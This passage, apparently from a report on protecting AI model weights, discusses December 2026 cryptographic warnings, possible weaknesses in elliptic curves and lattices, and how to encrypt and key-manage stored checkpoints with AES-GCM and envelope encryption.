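The estimate of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ applies to this version of the attack, and CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon. It is not yet known whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards. The way the standards scale gives them some protection. The speed-up appears as *n* grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by increasing *k* and keeping *n* at 256. Because *k* is in the exponent of the new attack's running time, the attack also needs more computation at the higher levels.

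### Why the reviewers still advise moving to lattices

CIRG recommended that organisations continue replacing older public-key methods with the post-quantum standards, mainly because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources. Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994, computes elliptic-curve private keys on such a machine. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites designs that attack a 256-bit curve with about 25 to 50 million (roughly 2²⁵) Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation in quantum computing. By comparison, the new lattice attack needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations.

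No publicly known quantum computer can break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, but the estimated requirements have fallen. Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* that a fault-tolerant machine with 20,000 trapped-ion qubits would be enough. A developer who stayed with elliptic curves because of Anthropic's paper would be choosing the weaker protection against quantum attack.

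Three of Anthropic's four papers also strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which use fully random tables. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on these lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. In a statement that the newsletter thezvi reproduces in full, Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, though it still rated ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

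A failed search for attacks is stronger evidence of security the harder the models searched. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort each attempt had taken. Without those details, a failed search is encouraging, but it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

CIRG also advised organisations to choose the highest security level that each application can support, and to combine schemes that are based on different mathematics. It urged NIST to standardise more alternatives. According to Otto, NIST has already chosen HQC, which does not use lattices, as a backup for key agreement.

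### What the official statements disclose

The warning of 2 December came in a press release and a technical advisory from the NSA, and in a joint statement by the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA addressed the press release and advisory to the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, the networks that carry classified information or support military and intelligence work.

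In the press release, the NSA said AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some encryption now in use. It called these findings, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, a "significant threat". In the joint statement, the three agencies said recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes both assessments.

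The agencies did not name the affected algorithms or say whether an attack needs a quantum computer. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that they also did not say how much security the algorithms had lost or what an attack would cost.

OpenAI and Anthropic added some detail in a joint statement dated 5 December. OpenAI and Anthropic said that:

- their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet;
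- the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed;
- NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them;
- they are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers;
- they do not pose an immediate threat to the public.

The companies confirmed that the government's warning referred to these findings. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they have restricted access to the results. They plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

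This settled whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice research, a question that had been open for three days. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) had reported on 2 December that this was unclear. The statement also narrows down what is wrong, because a flaw in the mathematics is not a programming error that a software update could fix. Post-quantum standards replace public-key methods but not AES, so the remedy suggests that the weakness is in public-key cryptography. It could be in elliptic curves, RSA (an older method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers) or older forms of key agreement.

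Two companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. The companies also noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The companies' secrecy may delay other attackers, but it does not stop a foreign laboratory from finding the same weaknesses with its own models.

### How both threat assessments can be true

In their current assessment, the agencies ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread. Valsorda (2026) suggests in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that this could mean an attack is already barely possible, but so expensive that few organisations could carry it out. If recovering one private key cost $50 million, nobody would do it to read a shopper's card number, but an intelligence service might do it to read a rival's military traffic or obtain frontier model weights from a recorded transfer.

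The two phrases would also fit a much smaller weakness. If a new method reduced a curve's security from 128 bits to 110, nobody could break the curve with it today, but the lost margin would matter to an agency that keeps equipment in service for decades and must protect its secrets for as long. The NSA also included quantum computers in its "significant threat", along with the new discoveries.

The agencies expect these capabilities to spread, including to cybercriminals, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). A developer therefore cannot take "no immediate and widespread threat" to mean that traffic recorded today will stay secret.

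### The dispute over the NSA's list

Much of the argument about what the companies found comes from one passage in the advisory. There, the NSA told operators to record which algorithms each system uses and to look for any that the agency has not approved. Its examples leave out RSA but include elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, EdDSA (a family of signature methods that includes Ed25519), and pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses mathematical groups of about 256 bits.

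Valsorda concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. The exclusions cover P-256 and the methods related to Curve25519, while P-384 and RSA with 3,072-bit keys remain acceptable as temporary fallbacks. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without major progress in building quantum computers, and the agencies mentioned no such progress.

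Hurst is less confident about what the same list implies. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect to see them in the advisory whether or not anyone had found a new attack. HS Today's *NSA Releases Future Quantum-Resistant (QR) Algorithm Requirements for National Security Systems* supports him. It reproduces a 2022 announcement in which the NSA told operators to keep following its older list until the post-quantum requirements took effect. Matishak and Martin add that none of the methods singled out for removal was approved for national security systems anyway.

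The timing also has an ordinary explanation, since the advisory came 30 days before an existing deadline. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* notes that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Hurst guesses that the NSA knows how slowly the government replaces equipment and expects AI to produce more unexpected mathematical results.

Hurst has the better argument about the list itself, because outsiders can learn very little from the names if the NSA would have printed the same ones in either case. Valsorda has stronger evidence in the NSA's changed position on hybrid key exchange, which combines an older method with a post-quantum one. The NSA had previously opposed it, but the advisory now explains how to configure it. Valsorda takes this concession as a sign of how quickly the agency wants people to move. It does not show that Curve25519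 is still sound, because the most widely available hybrid combines Curve25519 with ML-KEM, which would protect the connection even if the curve failed.

Hurst's broader suggestion was that the urgency might have an explanation other than a new attack. The joint statement of 5 December weakened it, because the companies confirmed real weaknesses, though they did not say where. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, meanwhile, kept its existing timetable, under which organisations with the most valuable data should finish their most important changes by the start of 2031. The centre is part of GCHQ, a close partner of the NSA. If it expected practical attacks on most web traffic within months, a deadline four years away would be hard to defend.

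### Moves away from P-256

More specific evidence came on 3 December, when the security writer Bruce Schneier reported that a reliable source had told him P-256 "was broken". *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes his post. The report is hearsay from one unnamed person, and Schneier said he did not know the details. He also warned that cryptographers use the word "broken" differently from most people. A cryptographer may call P-256 broken if an attack takes 2¹²⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, although nobody could carry out either attack.

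On the same day, Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from P-256. Google plans for Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, according to int08h, and encourages websites to replace their own P-256 keys. Certificate authorities' keys deserve priority because anyone who computed the private half of one could issue a convincing certificate for any server, including the one to which an AI developer sends its weights.

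The browser makers' decisions are stronger evidence than the NSA's list because they are new, costly and specific to P-256. Fear of quantum computers would be a poor explanation for singling out that curve, since a quantum computer that could break P-256 would probably not need to be much larger to break P-384. But the browser makers have not published a technical reason, so they may know about the attack or may be responding cautiously to the same public hints as everyone else.

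Even if P-256 is the affected curve, the danger depends on a question that int08h raises: what does an attacker need besides the public key? An attack that required thousands of signatures from the same key could threaten a server's identity key but not the one-time keys that protect a recorded transfer. If the attacker needed only the public key, recorded transfers would be exposed. A large calculation that could be done once and reused would be worse still, because every later attack on the same curve would take less computation.

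### The public mathematics behind the speculation

The companies have kept their methods secret, but published work suggests one way in which elliptic curves could be weaker than cryptographers thought. It begins with satisfiability, the problem of finding out whether any setting of *n* true-or-false variables obeys every rule in a formula, where a rule might be "*A* or *B*". Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the exponent must grow in proportion to *n* for any algorithm when the rules mention up to three variables each.

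In October 2026 OpenAI posted a preprint that claims to refute the hypothesis, and Anthropic published a refutation of its own. Their algorithms count the settings that obey all the rules. The exponent is of the order of *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows slightly more slowly than *n*. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate one of OpenAI's methods with two rules, "*A* or *B*" and "*B* or *C*":

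1. Five of the eight possible settings obey both rules. The rules share *B*, so the algorithm cannot count them separately and multiply the results.
2. In the second rule, the algorithm replaces *B* with a mixture, (1 − *T*) · *B* + *T* · *C*. At *T* = 0 this is the original problem.
3. At *T* = 1 the second rule mentions only *C*, and the problem splits. *A* and *B* have three good settings and *C* has one, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3.
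4. Between these points, the result follows the straight line 5 − 2*T*. From the value 3 and the slope −2 at *T* = 1, the algorithm works back to the answer, 5, at *T* = 0.

In a large formula, the line becomes a complicated curve. The algorithm calculates the curve's value and slopes at several points where the problem nearly splits into small groups, then uses them to reconstruct its value at zero. Most of the difficulty is in keeping the groups small without making the other calculations require too much computation.

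The result would matter a great deal to theory, but it would not help anyone solve a real problem faster. OpenAI did not state the constants in its general formula. If the hidden constant were 2, the algorithm would be faster than trying every setting only beyond about 10³² variables, and if it were 3, only beyond about 10¹²⁶. Dias and Lima extracted the constants from OpenAI's sharpest proof. For formulas with a limited number of rules per variable, the proof guarantees no gain until the number of variables and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. They assumed the proof was correct and did not check it.

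*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as false, while Dias and Lima note that the claim is still under independent review. The paper also shows that most conclusions drawn from the old hypothesis still hold in a slightly weaker form if researchers assume a more cautious hypothesis from 1990.

A faster algorithm for satisfiability helps with another problem only if translating that problem into satisfiability adds few variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples in which the natural translation needs about *n* · log *n* variables, which is enough to cancel the gain. A faster algorithm therefore doesn't automatically lead to attacks on cryptography. Researchers have nevertheless used OpenAI's result to construct slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. CIRG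 mentions these attacks as separate from Anthropic's quantum algorithm.

The next weakness concerned elliptic curves. Attackers have long had faster methods against key agreement that uses ordinary numbers and remainders, as in the example of the two data centres. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) notes that no equivalent is known for elliptic curves in general. This is why a 256-bit curve has been credited with 128 bits of security, while RSA needs keys of about 3,000 bits for the same strength.

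At the end of October, Akshima, Eike Kiltz and other researchers in Bochum posted a preprint that builds on the claimed refutation. According to the Czech technology site Root.cz, it describes an algorithm for ordinary computers that recovers a private key on a *b*-bit curve in expected time 2^O(*b*/(log *b*)^(1/4)). A team at Zhejiang University claimed a version without random choices, but it depends on a construction OpenAI has not described. Nobody had reviewed the papers when Root.cz reported on them. Neither estimates how much computation it would take to recover a P-256 private key, and nobody has publicly recovered a private key with these methods.

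The formula cannot settle whether P-256 is safe, because the letter O hides a constant that multiplies the exponent. For *b* = 256, the base-2 logarithm is 8 and its fourth root is about 1.68, so the exponent is the constant times 152. The same calculation works for P-384:

| Hidden constant | Steps for a 256-bit curve | Steps for a 384-bit curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2³⁰⁴ | 2⁴⁴⁹ |
| 1 | 2¹⁵² | 2²²⁴ |
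| 1/2 | 2⁷⁶ | 2¹¹² |
| Best known method, for comparison | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁹² |

If the constant is 1, the new algorithm is slower than the old one on both curves and catches up only when keys reach 65,536 bits. If the constant is 1/2, a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would break the smaller curve in under a day but would need more than 160 million years for the larger one. The second case would be consistent with everything the NSA and the browser makers have done. Root.cz suggests that the preprint may explain their choices, but the formula is easy to fit to them because anyone can adjust the constant.

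The Bochum algorithm may not be practical as it stands, because it would pose no danger to a 256-bit curve if it inherited constants like those Dias and Lima found. An AI company could still have found a much more efficient version, or an unrelated attack.

### Did the NSA already know in 2015?

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about sixteen years, so the AI companies may have rediscovered something the NSA already had. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that they did. He proposes that the agency knew of an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves and kept quiet because it was useful for surveillance. In his account, secrecy no longer protected anything once AI models could find the same attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Coltons Point Times' *Risk Assessment / Security & Hacktivism*, had already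 considered what would happen if the NSA made steady progress against elliptic curves, and expected P-256 to be the first standard curve at risk.

Wang first cites the 2015 list, in which the NSA dropped P-256 but kept P-384, which offers 192 bits of security. The agency also brought back RSA and older key agreement methods at sizes that offer only 128 bits. Elliptic curves therefore had to meet a higher standard than the methods they were supposed to replace. The NSA also advised suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves against "making a significant expenditure" to do so.

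The NSA gave quantum computing as its reason, in an announcement that Schneier on Security's *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World* discussed at the time. That reason explains the advice to suppliers quite well, since a company that switched to elliptic curves would soon have to switch again. But it does not explain why the NSA dropped P-256 but kept P-384 and RSA, because a large quantum computer would break all three.

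A desire for one simple list explains more. The older list had two levels, with P-256 for secret information and P-384 for top secret. The 2015 list had a single level for everything up to top secret, so the NSA kept the stronger curve. It dropped AES with 128-bit keys at the same time, and few people think this means it had broken AES. The lower requirement for RSA is also practical, because RSA needs slow keys of about 7,680 bits to reach 192 bits of security, and the NSA said it had realised that some older systems would remain in use much longer than planned. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *More Details on the NSA Switching to Quantum-Resistant Cryptography* (2016) likewise described the requirements as a stopgap for long-lived equipment.

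Wang also points to the NSA's opposition to hybrids, which add an elliptic curve to a post-quantum method. The curve adds little overhead and protects the user if the newer method fails, so he suspects that the agency saw no value in it. The NSA said it objected because hybrids are complicated and less efficient. Valsorda finds that explanation more believable because the agency changed its position in 2026, accepting hybrids as soon as they offered the fastest way to deploy ML-KEM.

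Wang's best argument is that the NSA could hardly have been confident in larger curves such as P-384 if it had learned of this attack only weeks earlier, since new attacks usually improve. But the agency may not be that confident. It accepts P-384 only where post-quantum methods are not yet available, and a larger curve gives more time against almost any attack that needs more computation as the key grows.

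Wang's argument that the NSA cannot be hiding a better attack on lattices is also weak. He assumes that an AI model can now produce every mathematical result that humans have discovered, but no published test supports this.

The conjecture has some support from history and from people who know the field. Wang reports that Alfred Menezes, who defended the NSA's curves in 2016, has the same suspicion. But the known facts about 2015 would also fit if the NSA had no secret attack and was simplifying its list and preparing for quantum computers. The companies could provide better evidence by publishing their method. If the method depends on the satisfiability results of October 2026, the NSA would have needed to discover those results eleven years early as well.

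## Encrypting stored weights

The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December 2026 appear to be in public-key cryptography. A developer can store weights without it, because the same company encrypts and decrypts the checkpoint and doesn't need to agree on a key with anyone else. Symmetric encryption, usually AES with a 256-bit key, is enough.

### From checkpoint to ciphertext

AES by itself encrypts a single block of 16 bytes. To encrypt a file, a program also needs a mode of operation, a procedure for applying the cipher to many blocks. Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) is a common choice because it also detects changes to the file. A developer could store a checkpoint with it like this:

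1. Split the checkpoint into parts.
2. For each part, generate a random 256-bit data key and choose a nonce, a 96-bit number that must never occur twice under the same key.
3. Encrypt the part with AES-256 in GCM. This produces ciphertext of the same length and a 16-byte authentication tag.
4. Encrypt ("wrap") the data key under the wrapping key.
5. Store the ciphertext, nonce, tag and wrapped data key together, and erase the unwrapped data key from memory.

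In envelope encryption, the developer encrypts the weights with data keys, then encrypts, or wraps, those keys with a wrapping key. The wrapped keys can sit beside the encrypted weights because they are useless without the wrapping key, which the developer guards separately. To replace the wrapping key, the developer re-encrypts a few short data keys without re-encrypting the terabytes of weights.

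A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 TB. NIST's standard for GCM, Special Publication 800-38D, limits each message to 2³⁹ − 256 bits, about 68.7 GB, so the developer needs to encrypt the weights in at least 30 parts. Each part adds 12 bytes for the nonce, 16 for the tag and 60 for the wrapped key with its own nonce and tag. With 30 parts, the total added is 2,640 bytes.

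The size limit comes from GCM's 32-bit counter. The program joins the nonce to the counter and encrypts the result with AES, which produces 16 random-looking bytes. It combines these with the first 16 bytes of weights by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Then it adds one to the counter and repeats this for the next 16 bytes. A 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion values, enough to encrypt 68.7 GB at 16 bytes each. Beyond that, the counter would repeat, and so would the random-looking bytes, called the keystream.

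### What authentication adds

Encryption alone does not stop someone from changing the weights. With XOR encryption, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted file. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a two-byte format with one sign bit and eight exponent bits. An intruder who can write to the storage but has no key could change a weight of 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸ by flipping its top exponent bit, and a single weight that large could wreck the model's output.

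An intruder who knows some of the original values, for example because the developer started from a model whose weights are public, can make less noticeable changes by replacing those values with chosen ones. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists copying, degraded performance and targeted attacks as possible results of stolen or altered weights.

The authentication tag prevents this. To compute the tag, GCM uses the ciphertext blocks as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates it at a secret value *H* that depends on the key, and masks the result with another AES output. When the program decrypts the file, it recalculates the tag and returns an error if it doesn't match the stored one. Even for the longest permitted part, a forger without the key has only about a one in 2⁹⁶ chance of success per attempt.

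The program can check the tag only after it has processed the whole part, and it should not use any of the weights before then. This is a good reason to use parts much smaller than 68.7 GB. The example model would need 31,250 parts of 64 MB each, and the extra data would still take up less than 3 MB.

A valid tag also doesn't show that a part belongs where the program found it. An intruder could replace part 7 with part 7 of last month's checkpoint, along with its old nonce, tag and wrapped key, and every check would succeed. The developer can detect this swap by having GCM authenticate the checkpoint's name and the part's number, which it can do without encrypting them. To detect someone restoring an entire old checkpoint, the developer also needs a separate, trusted record of which checkpoint is current.

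### What a repeated nonce reveals

If a program uses the same key and nonce for two files, it encrypts both with the same keystream. Here are four bits from each:

| | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1011 | 1001 |
| Keystream | 0110 | 0110 |
| Ciphertext | 1101 | 1111 |

A thief who XORs the two ciphertexts gets 0010, which is also the XOR of the two sets of weights because the keystream cancels out. If the thief knows the first file, perhaps because the developer released that version openly, XORing it with this result gives the second (1011 XOR 0010 = 1001), without attacking AES or finding the key. Even if both files are secret, the result shows which weights changed between two checkpoints.

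The repeated nonce also damages authentication. Both tags have the same mask, so combining them removes it and leaves an equation in which *H* is the only unknown. Solving it gives an attacker a list of candidates for *H*, and the right one lets the attacker forge tags under that key. NIST therefore warned in the 2007 draft of the standard that GCM "should not be deployed" unless users can ensure that nonces are unique (quoted in Route Fifty, *Guidelines for cryptographic authentication ready for review*, 2007).

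A counter can keep nonces unique, but nonces will repeat if a virtual machine restored from a backup resumes from an old count, or if two machines that share a key both start from zero. Random nonces need no coordination, but two can match by chance. NIST therefore limits a key to 2³² encryptions with random nonces, at which point the chance of a match is about one in 8.6 billion. That chance grows with the square of the number of encryptions, so at 2⁴⁰ it would be about one in 131,000.

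A checkpoint of 30 parts is far below the limit, but a system that encrypted a million training records a second under one key would reach it in 72 minutes. Using a new data key for each part removes the problem for the weights, since a key used only once cannot repeat a nonce. The risk is greater for the wrapping key because the developer reuses it. If two wrapped data keys share a nonce, someone who is entitled to one can calculate the other.

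NIST is working on a wider version of GCM. In its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), published in June before it had written a draft, it proposed 192-bit nonces and asked whether a limit of 2⁶⁴ encryptions per key would be enough. An existing alternative, AES-GCM-SIV, is safer if a nonce is repeated, because the repetition reveals only whether two messages are identical. The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) suggests it wherever unique nonces cannot be guaranteed, such as when several machines encrypt under the same key. AES-GCM-SIV has to process the data twice, so it encrypts at about two-thirds of GCM's speed, but its decryption speed is within 5 per cent of GCM's. The slower encryption matters little for checkpoints, which a developer writes once and may load on thousands of machines.

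### Who can still read the weights

A developer can encrypt stored weights at three levels. In disk encryption, the drive or the operating system encrypts the data and decrypts everything once the machine is running. Storage-service encryption, which is usual in large clouds, works file by file. In application-level encryption, the developer's own program encrypts the weights before it sends them to storage.

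| Where encryption happens | What it stops | Who can still read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Theft or careless disposal of a drive | Administrators and intruders on the running machine |
| Storage service | Also people who reach the stored data without going through the service | The service's operator and any account with permission |
| Application | Also the storage service and its operator | Anyone who can use the wrapping key or read the memory of the machines that decrypt the weights |

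Application-level encryption gives the most protection, but the developer has to write and maintain the code that handles nonces and keys. It protects much less against a cloud provider that runs both the key service and the machines that load the model. RAND's lifecycle guidance recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights. If that means a self-encrypting drive, it is worth having in case the drive is stolen, but it would not hinder an intruder on the running machine.

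### CryptoTensors, a published design

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that adds application-level encryption to Safetensors, a popular format from the AI company Hugging Face. A Safetensors file has a header listing the name, shape and position of each tensor (a table of weights), followed by the raw numbers.

To save a model, the program encrypts each chosen tensor under its own random key, for example with AES-256-GCM, and wraps the tensor keys under a master key. It puts the wrapped keys, nonces, tags and rules about who may decrypt the model in the header, and signs the header. To load the model, a program checks the signature and sends the header and information about its machine to a key service. If the machine satisfies the rules, the service returns the master key.

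The researchers tested a prototype on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Encrypting all 707 tensors of the largest model added only 178 KB to the file. Saving took about 60 per cent longer on average, and loading through the NumPy library took more than twice as long. AES caused little of this slowdown. When the prototype loaded a tensor of about 300 MB, decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds, and copying data in memory took most of the rest. At that decryption speed, a single process would need about six minutes to decrypt the 2 TB example, and many machines could share the work.

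Zhu and colleagues also suggest encrypting only the most sensitive tensors. In their tests, encrypting 10 per cent of an 8-billion-parameter model added about 5 per cent to the time needed to save it. They measured speed and memory, but not how well a thief could use or repair the remaining 90 per cent. This approach would be a poor choice for a frontier developer, because it would save only a few minutes and leave most of the model unencrypted.

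The header stays readable even when every tensor is encrypted, so that existing software can locate the tensors in the file. The tensor names and shapes in the header reveal much of the model's architecture. A developer who wants to keep the architecture secret would have to encrypt the header as well and lose some compatibility with that software.

The design also assumes a trustworthy key service, and Zhu and colleagues treat protecting that service as out of scope. This is reasonable for a file format, but the format can be no more secure than the service. The loading program enforces some of the rules, so a recipient who controls that program can remove them. The key service can enforce its own rules only until it releases the master key, after which an authorised recipient can decrypt the whole model and keep a copy.

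The signature covers each tensor's GCM tag, but the tag does not protect against changes made by someone who knows the key. An authorised recipient could alter the weights, adjust one block so that the old tag still matched, and pass the file on with the publisher's valid signature. Signing a cryptographic hash of each tensor would prevent this.

### What developers disclose and what the EU code asks

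A company that says it encrypts its weights "at rest" could mean encryption at any of the three levels. The statement is informative only if the company also says who can use the wrapping key. Anthropic's August 2026 list of controls does not mention encryption, so it specifies neither the level nor who can use the key. Zhu and colleagues say that large organisations rely on private clouds, encrypted delivery and legal agreements to control access to their models.

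Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chairs who drafted its security chapter expected that chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 providers of the most advanced models. Signatories first define the attackers they intend to stop, then choose measures to match.

Appendix 4.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to encrypting unreleased model parameters in storage and in transit "as appropriate", including with "at least 256-bit security" and with keys "stored securely on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)". Signatories also agree to decrypt the parameters only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off.

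AES-256 provides 256-bit security, but P-256, Curve25519 and even P-384 do not. A transfer encrypted with AES-256 would therefore not meet a literal reading of "256-bit security" if the two sides agreed on the key with any of these curves. The drafters may have meant only 256-bit keys, and "as appropriate" gives signatories some discretion.

The wording on key storage does not suit large developers well. A TPM is a security chip that normally belongs to one computer, but a developer with thousands of machines would usually keep its wrapping keys in a central HSM. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code allows a signatory to depart from a listed measure if it explains to the EU's AI Office how its alternative achieves the same objective.

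Appendix 4.2 does not require authenticated encryption. Its objectives concern unauthorised access and copying, and the code's specific measure against sabotage is to check training data for tampering. A developer could therefore fully comply with the encryption measure while using an encryption mode that lets an intruder alter stored weights unnoticed.

### If AES is weaker than it looks

All of this depends on AES, which scrambles each block of data in repeated rounds, 10 for a 128-bit key and 14 for a 256-bit key. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI model Claude Mythos Preview made the best attack on 7 rounds of AES-128 between 200 and 800 times faster.

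The attack saves time by looking up intermediate results in an enormous precomputed table. In the earlier version, one stage tried 256 possible values and looked up each one. Mythos found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so a single lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but other improvements made up for the extra time.

The attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). The amount of data is a bigger obstacle, because the attacker must get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing under a single key. That is as much data as 300 billion billion copies of the 2 TB checkpoint, and a developer who follows the limits on GCM would replace the key long before then. The attacker could not choose the blocks either, because in GCM the inputs to AES are nonces and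 counters, not the weights. The attack also leaves three rounds of AES-128 untouched, and AES-256 has four more rounds than AES-128.

Nobody can run such an attack to test it, so the improvement is theoretical. Anthropic said two of its researchers took nearly a month to become confident in it, and Cryptography Engineering doubts whether the whole speed-up would remain if someone worked out every detail. The way Mythos found it is more remarkable than the result. It worked almost entirely on its own, at a cost of about $100,000, after first reporting that there was nothing to find.

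Less studied ciphers may be at greater risk. Anthropic also reported preliminary results on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds took 2⁸⁶ steps, and Mythos found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher has not been broken, but this is a good reason to choose AES over a less studied cipher.

Cryptography Engineering also gives a general reason to expect symmetric ciphers to last longer than public-key methods. A public-key method needs a tidy mathematical structure so that only the owner of the private key can reverse a calculation, and attackers can look for other ways to exploit that structure. The designer of a symmetric cipher can make it as messy as speed allows. This makes it less likely that AES will suddenly be broken, but it does not rule out an attack that a state has kept secret.

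To guard against a secret attack on one cipher, a developer could encrypt each part of the weights twice, using two unrelated ciphers and independent keys, so that a thief would have to break both. Measurements from CryptoTensors suggest the extra computation would be modest. The developer would also have twice as many keys to manage, and losing either key for a part would make that part unreadable.

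Quantum computers are a smaller threat to AES-256 than to public-key methods. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method from 1996, finds one key among *N* in about √*N* steps. For a 256-bit key, that is 2¹²⁸ steps, as many as an ordinary search for a 128-bit key and just as infeasible. A 128-bit key would take 2⁶⁴ steps, or nearly 600 years at a billion steps a second. Adding machines helps less than in an ordinary search, since a million of them would finish only a thousand times sooner. Even so, the larger key adds so little overhead that there is hardly any reason to store weights under the smaller one.

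### What an elliptic-curve break would expose

Suppose an attacker has stolen an encrypted checkpoint and can compute P-256 private keys from public keys. If the developer used AES both to encrypt the weights and to wrap the data keys, the attacker can't use this ability on the stolen files.

The result is different if the developer wrapped the data keys with an elliptic-curve public key. This lets training machines save new checkpoints while holding only the public key, which an intruder on those machines cannot use to decrypt old ones. But the wrapped keys are stored beside the data, so an attacker who copied the checkpoint has them too. The attacker computes the private key, unwraps the data keys and decrypts the weights without having to break AES-256.

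The developer can quickly protect checkpoints that nobody has stolen yet by rewrapping the data keys with a symmetric or hybrid method and destroying every copy of the old wrapped keys, including those in backups. In the 2 TB example, that means replacing 30 short keys.

A break in elliptic-curve cryptography can also expose weights through the system that releases the keys. CryptoTensors encrypts its tensor keys with a symmetric cipher, but the prototype signs the header with Ed25519, one of the methods under suspicion since December 2026. The header contains the key service's access rules, so someone who could forge the signature could rewrite them to admit their own machine and then request the master key. The service would send it unless it also checked the request against rules of its own. Zhu and colleagues let users choose the signature algorithm, so a developer could switch to ML-DSA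 without changing how the format encrypts the weights.

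## Generating and guarding the keys

The wrapping key is only 32 bytes long, but anyone who can copy it, or get an HSM to use it, can decrypt every stolen checkpoint it protects.

### A wrapping key from creation to deletion

The people who could copy or use the key change over its life.

1. An entropy source supplies the first random bits. It is usually a circuit that measures electrical noise, or software that records the exact timing of events in the machine. The chip's maker could have designed the circuit to be predictable. On a rented virtual machine, the cloud provider controls everything the software measures.

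2. A random number generator stretches those bits into as many as the developer needs. The algorithm's designer may be able to predict it, as with Dual EC, and so can an intruder who reads its internal state. Two virtual machines started from the same saved image can even produce identical keys if neither collects fresh entropy first.

3. The HSM stores the key. Ideally it also generates the key internally and marks it as non-exportable, so that administrators can decide who uses the key but can't copy it. The manufacturer could still remove that restriction with a dishonest software update.

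4. In daily use, a machine sends a wrapped data key to the HSM, usually through a key service that checks permissions, and gets the unwrapped data key back. Every account with permission can use the wrapping key this way.

5. In rotation, the developer creates a new wrapping key at regular intervals and uses it for new checkpoints. The old key has to stay available until the developer has rewrapped the older data keys, so the same accounts can go on using it. Rotation limits how many checkpoints one stolen wrapping key opens, but does nothing about data keys that a thief has already unwrapped.

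6. The developer needs a backup, because losing the only HSM would make every checkpoint unreadable. It can copy the key in encrypted form to other HSMs or divide it among several people. Whoever controls enough of these backups can restore the key.

7. Deleting the last copy makes the encrypted weights unreadable, even in backups that everyone has forgotten. This works only if nobody kept the wrapping key or the data keys. Cloud key services usually wait days or weeks before deleting a key, in case the request was a mistake. An administrator can cancel the deletion during that time and use the key again.

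### Using a key without stealing it

An HSM makes a key hard to copy, but an intruder with a stolen login can still use the key. The key service accepts the login as valid and has the HSM unwrap the data keys, while the cipher and the HSM both work as designed.

A stolen wrapping key is more dangerous in the long run than a stolen login, because the thief can use it offline, without leaving a log entry, and on any ciphertext stolen later. A stolen login works only until the developer cancels it, and each request leaves a record. But the intruder may not need it for long. In the 2 TB example with 30 parts, thirty requests are enough to get the data keys, and cancelling the login afterwards does not take them back.

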